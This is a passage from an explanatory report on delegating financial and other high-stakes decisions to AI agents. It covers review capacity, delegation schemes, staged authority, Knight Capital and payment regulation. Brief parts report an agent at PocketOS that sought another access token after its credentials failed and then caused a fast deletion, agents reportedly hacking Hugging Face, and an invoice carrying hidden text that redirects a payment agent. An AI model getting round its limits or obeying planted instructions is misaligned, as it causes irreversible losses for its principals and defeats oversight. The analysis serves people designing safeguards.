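The improvement was larger than chance would easily explain, but the researchers call the analysis exploratory, and their labels for the coding errors are provisional. Better prediction also doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because a difficult stretch of work could cause both.

Yan and colleagues describe the clustering with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. In a simplified form, the error rate at time t is

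λ(t) = μ + Σ a·e^(−b(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the background rate, the sum runs over earlier errors at times tᵢ, a is the amount each error initially adds to the rate, and b sets how quickly that addition fades. Suppose an agent normally makes one error in ten hours, and each error adds 0.4 errors per hour, an amount that halves every hour. Just after an isolated error, the rate is 0.5 per hour, five times the normal level. Three hours later, it has fallen to 0.15. The full model has separate rates for false beliefs and wrong actions, in which each can make the other more likely.

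The researchers then trained a program to decide, in a simulated project, when a person should take over, how carefully to check and when to hand control back. They scored it on the quality of the work minus penalties for labour, risk and handovers. When the project started under AI control, the program scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. When it started under human control, the program scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for leaving a person in charge throughout. A version with no record of when errors had happened scored −97.2 from the human start, which was worse than leaving the person in charge.

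The best amount of supervision depended heavily on how strongly errors were assumed to trigger further errors. In projects that started under AI control, the person was in charge 0.9 percent of the time when this effect was half as strong as in the main setting, and 73.6 percent of the time when it was one and a half times as strong. A company would have to measure this effect for its own agent before using such a program.

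The simulation also assumes that the supervisor learns of every error immediately and that checking prevents later ones. Neither assumption holds for an error that nobody notices. The basic idea is still useful for errors that are noticed. A company could require closer review for several hours after each one instead of relying on reviewers' caution, which seemed to fade after a single correct task in the programming study.

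### One person, several agents

A manager who supervises several agents also has to decide whose question to answer first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a manager whose purchasing agents each lack one piece of information. An agent can search old records for it, ask the manager, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. In this model, an agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because it can keep working while it waits.

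The model also shows that no priority score calculated for each task separately always gives the best order. In one example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75 percent chance of finding the answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10 percent chance. With only these two tasks, the manager should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the manager can resolve, the manager should answer B first while A's agent searches. A's agent will probably find the answer itself, so the manager can then turn to the third task.

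Wang and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07 percent of the best possible, and 18 to 31 percent below that of three common rules. But the model assumes the manager always answers correctly, however many questions arrive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) drops that assumption and treats each referral as using up some of the reviewer's attention. It compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. Its results come from modelling, not tests on people.

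### Selective, informed and unhurried review

Human review could still be useful despite these failures. Its defenders can argue that most of the tests gave people too many requests, too little information or too little reason to slow down. Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

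Some evidence supports this view. Users of Claude Code reject only 3 percent of individual permission requests but 39 percent of the plans it presents, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge. Some of those rejections presumably reflect a change of mind, not an error in the plan. In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Repairing the code took part of the extra time, so the figures don't prove that slower review would have found more mistakes. Advanced programmers and very experienced radiologists got better results, which suggests that the reviewer's expertise also matters.

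Reviewing only selected cases gives reviewers much more time for each. If a manager has 100 hours a year to review 10,000 refunds and 100 large payments, each decision gets about 36 seconds. If the manager reviews only the payments, each gets an hour, which is enough to call the supplier and confirm the bank details.

Selecting which decisions people review can also make errors more common among the cases they see. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions. A tired reviewer who looks at everything and catches 14 percent of the errors leaves 86. If a rule instead selects the riskiest 500 decisions, these contain 60 of the errors, and a careful reviewer catches 80 percent of those, then 52 remain. The careful reviewer looks at a twentieth as many decisions and catches more than three times as many errors. But no one reviewed 40 of the 52 remaining errors, so the result depends at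 least as much on the selection as on the reviewer.

Agents differ in how well they help people choose which work to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

None of these studies tested selective, informed and unhurried review together on decisions worth millions, so an 80 percent catch rate is unproven until a company measures it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and warns in its earlier post that its automated check does not replace careful human review of such changes. In a small test on 52 real cases, that check let through 17 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

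### When there is no time for a veto

A person can veto an action only if they have enough time before the commit point to notice the problem, understand it and respond. The nine-second deletion at PocketOS left no time for that. Even ten minutes may be too short for an operator who has to work out from scratch whether a switching sequence is safe.

A veto can also fail when an agent takes too many actions for a person to review. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions an hour. A manager who needs two minutes to judge each one can review only 30 an hour, so the other 330 go ahead without review.

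A company can run drills to test whether a person's veto works in practice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring how long a person takes to respond to an alert, how long they then need to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. If the agent could send a payment that can't be recovered within that time, the company needs a delay or a guard that blocks the payment automatically. Yan and colleagues leave emergencies out of their model because a critical incident may require an immediate override.

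Waiting for a person's approval during a power grid emergency can cause a blackout, so operators have to decide in advance which lines the software may switch and under what conditions.

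## How much of a task to hand over

A company can also decide in advance which steps of its payment process to hand over to an AI system. Paying a supplier takes at least seven steps, and an error does more damage at some than at others.

| Step | If the agent gets it wrong | How far to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice and find the order and delivery note | A draft contains a wrong figure | The agent works alone |
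| Compare the three documents | A bad invoice passes, or a good one waits | The agent works alone, and an ordinary program checks the sums |
| Choose the payment date | The company misses a discount or runs short of cash | The agent works alone within a weekly spending limit |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Every later payment goes to the wrong account | A person first calls the supplier on a known number |
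| Draft the payment | A draft contains a wrong amount | The agent works alone |
| Release the payment | The company loses up to 2 million dollars | The agent works alone up to 20,000 dollars per payment and 100,000 per day, and a manager approves anything larger |
| Compare the bank statement with the books | An earlier error goes unnoticed | A separate system does this, not the agent that paid |

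Changing the bank details needs as much protection as releasing the payment, because every later payment will go to the new account. This holds even though the change itself moves no money and a clerk can restore the old details in seconds. The daily limit matters too, since without it the agent could lose 2 million dollars in a hundred payments of 20,000.

A company should also hand over each step only if the benefit of doing so outweighs the added risk. Suppose a large payment takes 200 dollars of staff time, including 50 for a manager's final approval. An agent that does the whole task and gets one payment in 20,000 wrong saves the 200 dollars but loses an average of 100 per payment to errors, for a net gain of 100. If the manager keeps the last step and catches 80 percent of the errors, the company saves 150 dollars of staff time and loses an average of 20 to errors, for a net gain of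 130. Dropping the approval saves money overall only if the agent gets fewer than one payment in 32,000 wrong.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule for dividing tasks, called contract-first decomposition. The delegator hands over work only if somebody can check the result precisely. If checking would be too subjective, costly or complex, the delegator keeps splitting the work until each piece fits an available check, such as an automated test. For example, "Is this invoice all right?" is hard to check, but it can be split into whether the amount matches the order, whether the warehouse received the goods and whether the account is on the verified list. A person should still decide whether it is wise to pay 2 million dollars this week, when a loan falls due on Friday, because that question can't be split any further.

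The same paper recommends that an agent which passes work to a second agent should give it only the permissions the work requires. For example, a second agent that reads invoices should be able to open them but not pay them.

### What the published schemes sort by

Several groups have published schemes for deciding how much authority to give an AI system. They differ mainly in what they look at.

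Tomašev and colleagues describe a task by eleven characteristics. Three matter most for high stakes: criticality (how bad the consequences of failure are), verifiability (how hard and expensive it is to check the result), and reversibility (whether the effects can be undone). For routine tasks that are easy to undo, an agent can hold standing permissions. For critical tasks, it should get access only when needed and only for that task, with a person's approval where appropriate. Irreversible tasks also need "liability firebreaks", the paper's term for points where the agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a person for renewed authority. Since an agent can't pay for a loss, the first option only works if its vendor or an insurer will cover it.

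MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a briefing from a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses only two dimensions, ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how far the data leave the answer open. Risk is how serious a wrong decision would be, including how hard it would be to reverse. The researchers developed the scheme from 30 interviews with executives at nine large companies. They illustrate it with One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that was running more than fifty AI agents in early 2026.

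| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Example at One NZ | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Choosing which customers a marketing campaign addresses | Automate |
| Consequential | Low | High | Upgrading a customer's plan | Automate within guardrails, while people monitor and handle exceptions |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Suggesting ideas for a campaign | Let staff experiment and pick the results |
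| Strategic | High | High | Balancing demand and capacity in the network | People decide, with analysis from AI |

One NZ's executives set one absolute limit for agents that deal with customers: they must never get a price wrong. The company uses that limit to decide which customer decisions to automate. Its agents resolve more than 60 percent of the questions customers ask in its app.

Rabanser and colleagues base the reliability requirement on the agent's role instead of the task. Moderate reliability may be enough if a person reviews the output before it takes effect, but an agent that acts without review needs to be much more reliable. An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They also suggest that an organisation set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a sandboxed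 pilot. However, how much review can lower the reliability requirement depends on the share of errors the reviewer catches.

The DeepMind and MIT schemes can treat the same payment differently. MIT CISR would class paying a $2 million invoice that matches its order and delivery note as a consequential decision, because the documents determine the answer and an error is expensive. Its briefing puts One NZ's agent for financial reconciliation, which is similar work, in the same category. A company using this scheme could therefore automate the payment within guardrails and have people review only exceptions. Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind want explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action, so a person would have to approve the payment even though nothing about it is unusual.

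For a 50-dollar refund, by contrast, the DeepMind rule is stricter than the matrix. Under the matrix, the refund is a routine decision, so the agent can make it alone. But the company probably can't get the money back, so the DeepMind rule, read literally, requires confirmation for the refund too.

Confirmation is worthwhile for the payment but not for the refund. The DeepMind paper allows this, since it also says that low-criticality tasks should run without interruption. But it doesn't weight its eleven characteristics, so two managers could apply it to the same task and reach opposite conclusions. The matrix is easier to apply, but it rates payment errors as high risk whether they can be compensated for or are irreversible.

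### Letting authority grow with a record

A company can also start an agent with little authority and extend it as the agent proves reliable. The usual first stage is shadow running, in which the agent decides on each invoice but a clerk still makes the payment, and someone investigates every case where the two disagree. Shadow running tests the agent's decisions but not its actions, so it would not reveal that an agent pays twice when a confirmation is lost.

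After that, the company can let the agent make small payments and raise the limit in stages. By the rule of three, n faultless payments put the error rate below 3/n. If the company saves about 10 dollars on each routine payment and wants errors to cost it no more than that on average, the limit can be

10 × n / 3 dollars

| Stage | What the agent may do | Faultless payments needed for the next stage |
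|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Decide, while a clerk pays | 300 |
| Small limit | Pay up to 1,000 dollars | 3,000 in total |
| Wider limit | Pay up to 10,000 dollars | 30,000 in total |
| Widest limit | Pay up to 100,000 dollars | |

Using the same arithmetic to justify handing over large payments would be a serious mistake if the system had only handled small ones. Handing over a large payment saves 200 dollars of staff time, and after 30,000 faultless payments the arithmetic would put the expected loss on a 2-million-dollar payment at 200 dollars at most, even if all 30,000 were small.

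The rule of three only applies to future payments of the same kind as those already made. Suppose nobody bothers to forge small invoices, one large invoice in fifty is forged, and the agent pays every forgery. Its record on small payments would stay perfect however long the company waited. If it were then given 100 large payments a year, it would lose about 4 million dollars in the first year. Large payments also differ in ways unrelated to fraud. For example, they more often depend on a contract with several stages. And 30,000 payments averaging 500 dollars total only 15 million dollars, as much as seven or eight large ones.

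Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can also build a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing the single score with separate credentials for each kind of work. A company would then keep a separate record for each class of payment. For decades, the record for the largest class will be too short to judge the agent by, so the company has to rely on guards, approval and tests with simulated invoices that include convincing forgeries.

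An agent's authority should also shrink after an error. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that cancel an agent's permissions, and those of any agents working under it, when its reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious. After an error, the company should stop all the agent's payments until somebody knows the cause, and only then work out the new limit. A software fault will recur on every similar invoice. If the error was bad luck, the limit needn't change much. A first error after 3,000 payments would raise the highest plausible error rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 630, and lower the limit from 10,000 dollars to about 6,300.

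Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can do harm. If a grid operator's software loses its permissions halfway through a switching sequence, it may have opened one line but not yet closed the one meant to take over its load. A circuit breaker for agents needs a rule for whether to complete the sequence or return to the last safe state.

One NZ introduces its agents to small groups of customers and checks the outcomes before extending them to more. Each agent has a named owner in the business; the chief financial officer, for example, owned the reconciliation agent. In marketing, staff first had agents write material for people to judge, and are now developing campaigns that agents run from end to end. According to MIT CISR, this increase in authority moves the work from exploratory to strategic, so the company needs to reconsider who is accountable for it.

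### Whether any system should have full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) oppose building any agent at the highest of five levels, which they define by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At the next three levels, it chooses which branch of the program to follow, then which tools to use, then which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits that people have set. They call only this level fully autonomous.

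The paper examines how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow, including efficiency and help for people who can't do a task themselves, but so do the risks to safety, security and privacy. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. At the fifth and highest level, the agent writes its own code and may get around such limits in a way nobody foresaw. The paper concludes that semi-autonomous agents have a better balance of benefit and risk, and finds "no clear benefit" in going further. It also describes a Cold War false alarm in which computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles flying towards North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

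This is a good argument against agents without limits, but it rules out less end-to-end delegation than its title suggests. A payments agent with a fixed set of tools and a $20,000 cap could make payments all day without anyone's approval and still be below the highest level of autonomy. Coding agents are closer to that level because they routinely write and run new code, and whether one reaches it depends on how well its sandbox contains it. The analysis lists harms that could grow with autonomy but does not estimate how often they occur. The missile alarm also supports the case for independent sources of information at least as much as the case for human control, because people who saw only the faulty screens would have had no reason to doubt them.

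Microsoft's position applies to agents at every level. Its draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) adds that a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and that any breach of the code counts as a failure.

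This ranking is attractive because it costs little and doesn't assume that people make better decisions than AI. If a guard blocks a payment and the agent gives up, a clerk has to spend an hour or two on it. If the agent finds a way around the guard, the company may lose 2 million dollars. The agent at PocketOS did its damage this way, by looking for another access token when its own credentials failed. In a bigger case, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, which Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called "a warning shot".

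A code of conduct cannot block a model's actions as a guard can. Suleyman said that Microsoft would use its code to train models after six weeks of public comment, and Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page draft is meant for models developed from 2027 on. Nobody yet knows how reliably those models will follow it. Giving up on a task, like a guard's refusal, is also safe only when the task can wait.

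Others would delegate any decision that AI makes better than people do. Mitchell and colleagues mention proponents who hope that AI will offset human error and irrationality, and a comparison of error rates can support this view. If a clerk gets one large payment in 1,000 wrong and an agent one in 10,000, keeping the clerk costs the company an extra 1,800 dollars per payment on average, or 180,000 a year. With Waymo's cars, the losses are injuries instead of money, and insisting on a human driver means accepting crashes that software would have avoided. Anyone who wants to keep people in charge on principle should say how much additional loss or injury they would accept.

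But an agent that does better than a person may still do worse than the two working together. With a manager who catches 80 percent of its errors, the same agent gets one payment in 50,000 wrong. Each approval costs 50 dollars and prevents an average loss of 160 dollars. The rule also requires evidence that the AI does better, which Waymo has for ordinary driving but hardly anyone has for rare, large decisions. Accuracy also doesn't determine who has the right to decide. Even if a utility's software chose very well which district loses power, residents could still want somebody they can hold to account.

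In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies disagreed publicly about how much decision-making to hand over to AI. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and think that in many cases it should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, and that he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios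 stood by its report.

Amodei distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Most decisions a company might delegate are clearly tasks. Decisions about power grids are harder to classify, because software that decides whom to disconnect in a shortage completes a task but also distributes a loss among the public.

### How much organisations and people delegate now

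The best usage data come from AI companies, which probably delegate more than most. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, though people still supervised that work. At Google, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Neither figure covers decisions that could lose millions in one step. In the survey of 86 deployed systems, three-quarters rely mainly on people to evaluate the work, which also suggests that handing over a whole task is still the exception.

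Between April and July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 adults in the United States who had used AI before (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). Each person rated nine everyday or work tasks from a pool of 45, one from each of nine areas of life. The main question was how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

| Area | None of it | The entire task |
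|---|---|---|
| Communication | not reported | 25.3% |
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | 16.0% | 15.0% |

More than two-thirds of the answers were in between. Since the question assumed that the AI could do the whole task, doubts about its ability should explain only part of this reluctance. Personal finance divided people more than most areas did. It had the third-highest share who wanted to hand over everything and the second-highest share who wanted to hand over nothing.

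Trust was the best predictor of how much automation people wanted. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, people who trusted the AI one point more on a five-point scale wanted about half a point more automation, while worries about privacy made no measurable difference. On average, people trusted an AI agent alone less (3.02 out of 5) than a human worker (3.41) or a person and an AI working together (3.43).

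The participants were probably keener on AI than the public is, since 62 percent had a positive view of it. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. They also cite a study by Shao and colleagues of 844 work tasks, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary.

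Participants who wanted at least some automation described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Many wanted it to do most of the work and leave the last step to them. One person wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming", which puts the approval at the commit point. But only 8.8 percent of the answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say. The wish may be more common, because participants were asked how the AI should do the task, not who should have the final say.

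## Large financial commitments

A person's approval at the commit point matters most when nobody can undo what follows, and some financial commitments are much easier to get out of than others. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the company has to persuade the recipient to return the money. If the agent buys the wrong shares, the company can sell them within minutes, perhaps at a loss. If it signs a ten-year lease on the wrong factory, the company may have to keep paying for a decade and may not discover the mistake for several years.

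| Commitment | Way out | When an error usually shows | Best protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The recipient or a bank returns the money | Hours to weeks | Verified accounts, spending limits and a delay |
| Market position | The company sells what it bought, or buys back what it sold | Minutes | Automatic limits on orders and total exposure |
| Contract or investment | The company negotiates, pays a fee or finds a buyer | Years | A person's decision, and an exit agreed in advance |

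The right to leave a contract early can be worth a lot. Suppose the factory's ten-year lease costs 1 million dollars a year, and there is a 20 percent chance that the company will learn by the end of the second year that it doesn't need the factory. A clause that lets it leave then for 500,000 dollars cuts the cost of the mistake from 10 million dollars to 2.5 million. On average the clause saves 1.5 million dollars, so the company should accept a somewhat higher rent to get it. An agent can draft such a clause and estimate its value, but the results of these contracts come too slowly for the agent's record to justify letting it sign alone.

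### When a payment becomes final

Settlement finality is the point at which a transfer between banks becomes legally irrevocable, even if the paying bank then fails. Banks need it because they pass money on quickly. Suppose bank A mistakenly sends bank B 2 million dollars, and B uses the money to pay bank C. If A could cancel its transfer that evening, B might be unable to cover its payment to C. Finality stops the problem from spreading by leaving the loss with the bank that made the mistake.

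The recipient may not have a right to keep the money. The payer's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return it, and the payer can sue. Both work much better with an honest supplier than with a fraudster. Card payments are easier to reverse, because cardholders can dispute a charge weeks later, but companies rarely pay $2 million invoices by card.

British law gives some fraud victims other ways to get their money back. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the London security think tank RUSI, describes two. If the payer never consented to a payment, the bank has to refund it promptly. If a fraudster tricked the payer into consenting, a scheme that began in October 2024 requires reimbursement, but only for consumers, charities and very small businesses, and with an initial limit of 85,000 pounds per claim. A larger company that has lost millions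 gets nothing from the scheme. Reimbursement also only moves the loss from the victim to the banks, since the fraudster still has the money.

A payment made by an AI agent may fit neither route. RUSI gives the example of a small business whose agent pays invoices below 1,000 pounds. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money to that account. The bank can argue that the owner consented to the payment by authorising the agent to settle invoices. The reimbursement scheme covers payments where a fraudster deceives a consumer, but here the fraudster deceived only software. RUSI distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers at verified accounts from permission to choose recipients, and notes that the rules don't make clear which one a customer grants when setting up an agent.

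A delay before settlement helps whoever would bear the loss. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) notes that British payment firms may now hold certain payments for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to contact the customer. The hold helps only if something looks suspicious, and a well-forged invoice may not.

### How agents are allowed to pay

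Payment companies have begun to build schemes in which the agent carries proof of what it may do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are digital records of what the user allows, such as "running shoes, at most 120 dollars, by Friday". Each has a cryptographic signature that no longer matches if anybody alters the record. A second mandate fixes the exact goods and price, and the seller and the bank can check both mandates before they accept the payment. Visa and Mastercard instead give the agent a token that replaces the card number and that the cardholder can restrict or cancel. According to Traders Union's *UK plans payments rule changes for stablecoins and tokenized deposits*, another scheme, x402, aims to let agents pay for online services in stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. Stablecoin payments generally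 can't be disputed the way card payments can, so x402 suits small purchases better than large ones.

A signature proves that the user set a limit, but not that the seller is honest or the purchase is sensible, so the size of the limit matters more than the strength of the cryptography. An agent that may spend $500 a day for 30 days can lose $15,000. If its owner checks the account every week and can cancel the authority at once, it can lose at most about $3,500.

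*The Mills Review*, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published in July 2026, recommends limits of this kind. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, consumers must be able to give agents authority that is bounded, revocable and verifiable. The review also calls for an agent ID, so that a bank can tell which agent is acting and for whom. British law doesn't yet define such an ID.

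Nobody has settled who bears the loss when an AI agent stays within its mandate but pays a fraudster. In a consultation that ran from July 14 to October 6, 2026, the Treasury said that Britain's payment regulations predate AI agents and asked whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need to change. In October, Buckingham Capital Consulting reported in *UK payment services regulation 2026* (2026) that nothing had changed yet for firms. In remarks quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, named consent to multiple transactions and liability for mistaken or fraudulent ones among the biggest open issues.

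There is a case for making the payer, the bank or the agent's developer bear the loss. A payer who bears the loss has a reason to set tight limits. A bank sees payments from many customers and can notice when fifty of them start paying the same new account. Only the agent's developer can make it ignore hidden instructions. Putting the whole loss on one of them would weaken the others' reasons to take care, so it seems sensible to divide it. Until the law sets a division, a company has to check its contracts with its bank and its software vendor to find out who bears the loss.

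### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Market positions are easier to reverse than payments, but software can build them up so quickly that reversing them ruins the firm. Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On August 1, 2012, faulty software cost it more than 460 million dollars. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) presents the findings of Knight's regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying most of them.

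Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. SMARS still contained a function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares it had bought or sold, and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

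In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on August 1. The code reused the flag, or switch, that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth, and no second person checked the work.

When trading opened, the seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. From 212 customer orders, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of other stocks that it would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so other investors also got better or worse prices than they should have.

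Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

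Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians searched for the fault while the system kept trading. They made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused Power Peg to run on those as well.

The SEC lists several simple precautions that could have prevented the loss, such as having a second person check the installation, connecting the emails to Knight's monitoring, or retesting Power Peg in 2005. Each addresses a particular cause, while an automatic limit on the firm's total exposure would have contained the loss whatever the cause. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $148 million per minute, and Knight lost about 7 percent of their value. If the positions grew steadily and lost the same share at any size, different ways of stopping would have given these results.

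| What stops the trading | Time until it stops | Loss (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure limit of 2 million dollars | 1 second | 140,000 |
| Exposure limit of 100 million dollars | 41 seconds | 7 million |
| A person disconnects the system | 5 minutes | 51 million |
| What happened | 45 minutes | 460 million |

A limit on the size of each order would not have prevented the losses, because the average trade was for about 100 shares and lost about 115 dollars.

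Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly 7.5 million dollars. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC (2013) fined it 12 million dollars for the 2012 failure, in the first case under the market access rule.

### Limits, kill switches and circuit breakers

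The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls that screen orders before they reach an exchange. The controls must reject any order that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also reject any order that appears to be a mistake because its price or size is out of range or it duplicates an earlier order. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

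These controls are guards, like those on aircraft and in nuclear plants. A limit of 100 million dollars holds whether the order comes from a person, a fixed program like SMARS or a language model that has misread the news. A company can set similar limits on contracts if it counts the whole commitment. A ten-year lease at 1 million dollars a year should count as 10 million against an agent's limit, and the amount counted for a subscription that renews automatically should include payments beyond the first term.

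A kill switch cancels a system's outstanding orders and prevents new ones. It doesn't close existing positions, so Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had bought before using one. The switch can also stop a system between two linked trades, such as buying foreign shares and selling the foreign currency to cover the exchange-rate risk. A firm therefore has to decide beforehand who may use the switch and when, and what happens to half-finished trades. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

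Exchanges have their own safeguards, called circuit breakers. In the United States, all share trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent it stops for the day. Separate rules restrict sudden moves in single stocks. Circuit breakers give people time to check whether a fall has a good reason, but they protect the market more than a firm that makes a trading mistake. Knight, for example, lost 460 million dollars on a day when the index hardly moved. Breeden has also discussed stopping trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

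### How banks check their models

Limits on exposure work because software can count dollars. Banks also rely on models whose errors are harder to see, such as one that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. They manage this risk in three main ways. In validation, they check whether the model's design makes sense and whether its predictions come true. In independent challenge, people who didn't build the model and have the authority to reject it look for its weaknesses. In monitoring, banks repeat the checks while the model is in use, because borrowers and the economy change.

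If a model predicts that 2 percent of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults, and chance would rarely change that number by more than 30. If 300 borrowers default, either the model is wrong or conditions have changed, and the bank should stop relying on the model until it knows which.

An AI agent is harder to validate this way. It is opaque, it may change with each update, and it takes many different actions instead of producing one number that the bank can later compare with the outcome.

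US bank regulators' main guidance on models doesn't cover AI agents. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing guidance from 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC's bulletin on the change, excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also states that the guidance isn't enforceable and that examiners won't criticise a bank for departing from it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general risk-management obligations still apply to generative and agentic AI.

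The OCC (2026) followed in November with a framework for bank examiners, which fills some of the gap. It calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility, financial impact, autonomy and the scope of an agent's permissions among the factors a bank may consider. For more consequential uses, a bank may also test whether it can detect a failure, suspend the agent and recover. The framework uses "may" throughout because it creates no enforceable requirements.

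*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, in September received their own questions and risk tiers for examining AI. Federal rules require automatic limits when an agent sends share orders through a broker, while a similar agent that releases a bank's payments is subject to general duties and to advice on how examiners might think about it.

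### Britain, the European Union and Singapore

The FCA has so far applied its existing rules to AI agents instead of writing new ones. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator's November 2026 guidance leaves responsibility with the regulated firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms have to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and how they would control it in real time and under stress. They should also consider whether to accept payments ordered by a customer's agent, and what liability they would take on if they did.

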